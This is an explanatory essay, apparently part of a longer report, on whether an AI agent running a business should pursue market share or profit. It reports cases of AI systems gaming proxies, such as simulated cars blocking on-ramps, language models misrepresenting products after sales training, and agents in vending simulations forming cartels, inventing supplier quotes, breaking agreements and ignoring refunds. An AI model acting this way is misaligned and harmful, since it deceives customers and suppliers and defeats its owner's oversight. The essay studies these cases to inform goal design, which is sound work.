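The agent might achieve its whole gain through Z, so the owner needs to know how large the average of Z can become. That depends on how far the agent departs from past behaviour. Let p be how often a decision occurred in the past, in a given situation, and q how often it occurs under the agent. The departure, χ² (chi-squared), is the average of (q/p − 1)² over past behaviour. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, implies that the average of Z cannot exceed √χ². Therefore:

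true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

An agent that always does what bakeries used to do half the time has a χ² of 1. The χ² rises to 4 if bakeries did it a fifth of the time, and to 99 if they did it 1% of the time.

Suppose r is 0.4 and the agent raises share by one standard deviation. An r of 0.4 is a high estimate, because share and sixteen other factors together explained at most about a fifth of the variation in profit in Ravenscraft's data, so the correlation with share alone could be at most about 0.45. If χ² is 1, the guaranteed gain in profitability is (1 − 0.917) / 0.4, or 0.21 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, it is (1 − 1.833) / 0.4, or −2.1 standard deviations. If ROI has a standard deviation of 10 points among bakeries, the owner is guaranteed about 2 more points of ROI in the first case, but the formula allows a fall of up to 21 points in the second.

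A negative limit is not a forecast of a loss, and this one is more pessimistic than it needs to be. The same assumptions lead to a tighter limit:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

It gives 0.4 when χ² is 1 and −1.2 when χ² is 4. The same correlation and the same gain in share can still accompany either a useful improvement or a serious loss, depending on how unusual the agent's methods are.

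There is no such limit for something that never happened under the base policy, because p is then zero. If no bakery in the data ever sold bread for less than the cost of its ingredients and delivery, the owner can't learn from the data how badly that would turn out.

The formula also assumes that the same decision in the same situation has the same average result for the agent as it had in the past. This is a problem with surveys of firms, which may not record everything relevant about the situation. Suppose only bakeries with excellent bread opened a second shop, and they gained both share and profit. The data would then contain no case like that of an agent opening a second shop for a bakery with ordinary bread. If the survey did not record bread quality, the bakery's owner would calculate a small χ² and trust a guarantee that does not apply to her.

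### Staying close to past behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal was a low total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed, which correlated with that goal under ordinary driving. When the program optimised average speed, its cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true score fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Optimising the proxy also brought the true score below the base policy's in the other four settings, which included managing a pandemic and giving insulin to diabetics.

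The bakery's agent does something similar when it drops every kind of bread except sourdough. The average improves because the agent has excluded the poor results.

Laidlaw and colleagues then subtracted from the proxy a penalty for departing from the base policy. With the best-performing form of penalty, the traffic score was −1,150, better than the base policy's and close to the −930 of a program trained on the true goal. However, they reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and an owner who cannot measure that reward could not choose the strength this way.

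Their results also depended on what the penalty covered. In the insulin simulation, a program could stay close to the base policy in each decision, giving only slightly less insulin than usual, and still leave patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the situations the program reached improved on the base policy there, but penalizing individual decisions did not. Similarly, a bakery's agent that cuts the price by half a percent each week never makes an unusual decision, but after a year it has lowered a $5 loaf to $3.85. The owner would need to limit the price itself as well as the size of each change.

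### The case for share as a measure

Market share is a useful measure of an agent's work because it can be calculated sooner and more often than profit. A bakery can count its deliveries every week, and if a trade body publishes the town's total, the owner can work out her share long before an accountant finalizes the year's profit. An agent that learns from feedback may need thousands of results, and it would learn very little from one profit figure a year.

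Share also removes the effect of events that hit the whole market. Suppose a poor tourist season cuts the restaurants' purchases by 10%, and the bakery's sales fall in proportion, from 80,000 loaves to 72,000. The bakery's share of loaves is still 16%, but its profit drops from $30,000 to $14,000, and an owner who looked only at profit might conclude that the agent had done badly.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this use of comparisons in "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982). When an employer can see an employee's results but not the effort behind them, other people's results help the employer judge that effort if they provide information about the conditions everyone faced. Holmström concluded that competition between employees is useful only for this information.

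That conclusion is a better argument for looking at rivals' results than for making it a goal to outdo them. The owner can calculate that a bakery with 16% of a market of 450,000 loaves should earn $14,000, and judge the agent's profit against that figure. This removes the effect of the tourist season without rewarding the agent for selling below cost. Market share also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions. It rises if a rival's oven breaks down, and may fall if a national chain opens in the town.

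Another argument is that profit is also a proxy. The owner cares about the bakery's earnings over many years, and an agent can raise this year's profit at the expense of later years. If it skips $15,000 of oven maintenance, profit rises by half. If it buys cheaper flour, profit may rise until the restaurants notice. The owner could then see the damage in a falling market share before it appears in the accounts.

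The case for pursuing market share is strongest in markets with network effects. An agent that maximises this year's profit from a new messaging service would probably charge early users too much and lose the market to a rival. Even in these markets, the owner wants share only because she expects it to bring profit later.

### Training language models to win customers

The experiment closest to giving an AI a market share goal is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon's product descriptions. For each product, another language model played 20 customers with different personalities, each of whom chose between two pitches. El and Zou trained the models on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the customers'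 comments. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new products.

The models did not set prices or control costs. A model's score was the proportion of choices it won against its untrained version, which is a share of customers in a two-seller market. Llama won 56.3% of the choices after training on preferred pitches alone and 55.9% after training on the comments as well. Qwen barely improved, winning 50.1% and 50.5% respectively.

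El and Zou also checked whether the pitches misrepresented the products. One product description for a watch case didn't specify a material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch, but a trained version's pitch mentioned the case's "soft and flexible silicone". Llama misrepresented 2.3% of products before training, 2.4% after training on preferred pitches and 2.6% after training with comments. For Qwen, the figure rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with the first method and 1.3% with the second. The rates rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

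El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% with the method that produced the 6.3% gain. The relative figures make small changes look large. An increase from 2.3% to 2.6% amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated the check three times with similar results, which shows that the checking model was consistent but not that another training run would give the same result.

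The effect was much clearer in social media posts, where the models competed for readers. Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% when it trained with comments, or about 32 more posts in 1,024. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training, even though its posts also became more popular. In simulated elections, where the score was a share of votes, disinformation increased moderately for both models. Training a model to win a larger share can therefore make it less honest, but does not always.

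Real people preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirmed that the sales training worked. But neither they nor the simulated customers bore the consequences of buying a case falsely described as silicone. A real seller would face returns and bad reviews, which might make deception less successful. And because every sale was equally good for the seller, the experiment cannot show whether a profit goal would have led to more honest pitches.

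### AI agents running a business for profit

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has had agents run a simulated business with the goal of making money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year, setting prices, managing stock and negotiating with suppliers. The agent's main score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents have machines at the same location.

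These tests are useful for comparison because the agents were not told to gain share. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they badly needed stock.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models in the series, and had dropped their other deceptive practices. It also made less money. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

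Fable 5 also told a supplier about a lower quote that did not exist. It planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could control the competitor's prices. It described price-fixing as unethical and illegal but pursued it later in the same run. Despite these tactics, it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) covers a newer model, Opus 5, which reached a record average balance of $11,182. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Opus 5 also ignored customers who were owed refunds and offered other operators a bulk discount if they followed its retail prices.

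A profit goal does not prevent misconduct, and it encourages some kinds that a share goal would not. An agent that seeks profit has a reason to join a cartel, because high prices raise profit, whereas an agent that seeks only share has a reason to undercut the cartel. The agent's owner is the first to lose money from undercutting, while a cartel's high prices take money from customers. Either agent could gain by misleading customers or making a rival dependent on it.

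But a share goal does not rule out every kind of collusion. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), an overview of such simulations, describes agents with competing profit goals that divided markets between them. Suppose two bakeries each have half the market for sourdough and half the market for rolls. If one stops selling rolls and the other stops selling sourdough, each has 100% of the only market it still serves. Both can then charge more, and an owner who measured share of the served market would see that share double.

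### Tests that vary only the goal

Differences between El and Zou's results and those of Andon Labs cannot be attributed to the goal, because the models, tasks and opportunities to cheat also differed. A direct test would keep the model, market and competitors the same and change one sentence of the model's instructions, from maximising profit to maximising market share. Researchers could then compare the final balance, market share and number of false statements.

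Suitable simulations already exist, but they usually give agents profit as the goal. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) instructs sellers in an online marketplace to treat total profit as their "sole objective". The sellers can offer goods of high or low quality, so researchers could use the same market to test whether a market share goal makes an agent more or less willing to pass off low-quality goods as high-quality ones.

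*Market-Bench* (2026) gives agents the goal of maximising cumulative profit without going bankrupt. They bid for scarce supplies, then set retail prices and write slogans. A high bid secures stock but raises its cost, and a low retail price sells more of it at a smaller margin. Agents pursuing market share should differ most from agents pursuing profit in these bids and prices. The simulation already records each agent's unit sales and profit.

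*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a goal, because it includes simulations in which the agents had no assigned objective. It compares them with a 2011 experiment on people, in markets where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. In the human experiment, sellers with at least one customer averaged about 1.5 or 1.6 customers. Among the agents without an objective, the average was between 2.6 and 3.4 in four versions of the market. Trade was thus concentrated on fewer sellers, even though nobody had told the agents to seek share. Researchers studying share goals would need a comparison group without an objective, or they might mistake concentration that would have arisen anyway for an effect of the goal.

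### Simulators that build in the disputed effect

The result of even a well-designed comparison of goals would depend on how the simulated market works. An agent with a share goal may do well if the programmer made unit costs fall as share rises, and will probably lose money otherwise. So the result would reflect the programmer's view of the PIMS dispute.

Dickinson (2006), in *The Invalidity of Profit=f(Market Share) PIMS Validation of Marketing Games*, raised this problem for the games that business schools use in teaching. A. J. Faria and William Wellington had proposed using PIMS "laws" to test whether such games were realistic. One test was whether the correlation between share and earnings in the game was above 0.5. Dickinson objected that a game may include no economies of scale, experience effects or market power, in which case share cannot raise profit. Any correlation would then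 come from something else, such as the players' skill, and would be a poor reason to call the game realistic.

The threshold had little support. Robert Buzzell and Bradley Gale had called share and profitability "strongly" related, and Faria and Wellington took 0.5 from a statistics textbook's description of large correlations. Seven of their eight correlations were below 0.5, but they reported all eight as significant because they had tested whether the correlations differed from zero.

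Results from Dickinson's own game, in which companies compete in four product markets, show that a single correlation between market share and profit may reveal little. Dickinson correlated share with profit for each company over nine rounds. In one market, the highest and lowest correlations differed by 1.94, out of a possible 2, so some companies earned more as their share grew and others earned less under the same rules.

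An AI agent trained in a simulator that reproduces the correlation between market share and ROI can still learn the wrong strategy, because different causes can produce the same correlation. Suppose that in two simulators, businesses with 10 more points of share have an ROI 5 points higher. In the first, share lowers costs and produces the whole difference. In the second, skilled players win both more share and more profit, and share itself has no effect. If an agent gives up 2 points of ROI to gain 10 points of share, its ROI rises by a net 3 points in the first simulator and falls by 2 in the second. An agent that learned in the first and then worked in a market like the second would keep paying for share that didn't raise its profit.

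Unlike researchers with company records, the designer of a simulator can test whether market share affects profit by raising one business's share while holding its product and management constant. The test shows how share affects profit in the simulator, but the same relationship may not hold in real markets. It would be sensible to report any test of a share goal under several assumptions about that relationship, including one in which share has no benefit.

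### Three kinds of instruction

An owner who still wants to use market share can make it the agent's only goal, combine it with a minimum profit, or give the agent a profit goal and monitor market share herself. The table applies each option to the bakery's price, with the same costs and customers as before.

| Instruction to the agent | Price of a loaf | Share of loaves | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
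| Maximise share of loaves | Free | 56% | −$970,000 |
| Maximise share of revenue | $2.80 | 34% | −$164,000 |
| Maximise share, with no loss | $4.13 | 23% | $0 |
| Maximise share, with profit of at least $20,000 | $4.50 | 20% | $20,000 |
| Maximise profit, while the owner monitors share | $5.00 | 16% | $30,000 |

An agent whose only goal is market share has no reason to limit its losses. Giving it that goal could make sense only if every way of gaining share were profitable, and the owner would have to rule out the unprofitable ways one by one.

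A profit floor prevents the worst results, but the agent then spends all profit above the floor on gaining share, so with a floor of $20,000 the bakery earns $20,000. The owner therefore has to choose the floor as carefully as she would choose the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues argue more generally that constraints move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good limits.

The kind of floor also matters. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. Its instructions told it to make profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. That limit would be very weak if the agent's goal were market share. A bakery with $100,000 in the bank could spend all of it on payments to 40 restaurants without its balance falling below zero.

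An annual floor can also be too strict. In the earlier temporary price cut example, the bakery earned $20,000 in the first year and $50,000 in the second, because half of its new customers stayed. A floor of $30,000 a year would have forbidden the price cut, while the same floor on the two-year average would have allowed it. But a longer period also lets the agent lose money for longer before anyone can say it has failed. Over either period, an agent can meet a floor on reported profit by postponing maintenance or, as Opus 5 did, by ignoring customers' refunds.

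If profit is the goal and share is only an indicator, the agent gains nothing directly from raising share by paying to win customers or dropping a product. The owner can still learn from changes in share. If profit rises while share falls, the agent may be buying cheaper flour and losing restaurants. If share rises while profit falls, it may be charging too little or investing in customers who will become profitable later, and the owner can ask the agent which it is.

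Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that metrics are useful for measuring and motivating, but warns that applying them naively can undermine the original goal. An indicator can become a goal if the agent learns that the owner intervenes when market share falls. The students who ran health-care plans lowered their prices when they could see market shares, even though their goal was still profit. The owner could avoid some of this by having someone else define the market and calculate the share, and by not sending the figure to the agent.

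She should also investigate a share that is too high. Paul Bloom and Philip Kotler argued in 1975 that a company should look for its best share instead of the largest one, and reduce its share if it has passed that point. Leading the market does not show that a company is near its best share. Dickinson cites a study in which Carolyn Woo compared 71 market leaders that had a pretax ROI above 40% with 41 that had less than 10%.

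Monitoring market share does little about the cartels and false quotes that appeared when agents had a profit goal. Those problems require rules about conduct and someone who reads the agent's messages. Telling the agent to behave well may not be enough, since El and Zou's models misrepresented products after being told to be truthful. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* also describes research in which only strict enforcement curbed collusion between agents.

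For the bakery, a profit goal with share as an indicator is the best of these instructions, because nothing in the example makes share valuable in itself. A new messaging service might reasonably make share the goal, with a floor on profit over several years. Its owner would need to estimate beforehand what an additional user will be worth, cap what the agent may spend to win one, and check after a few months how many of the new users have stayed.
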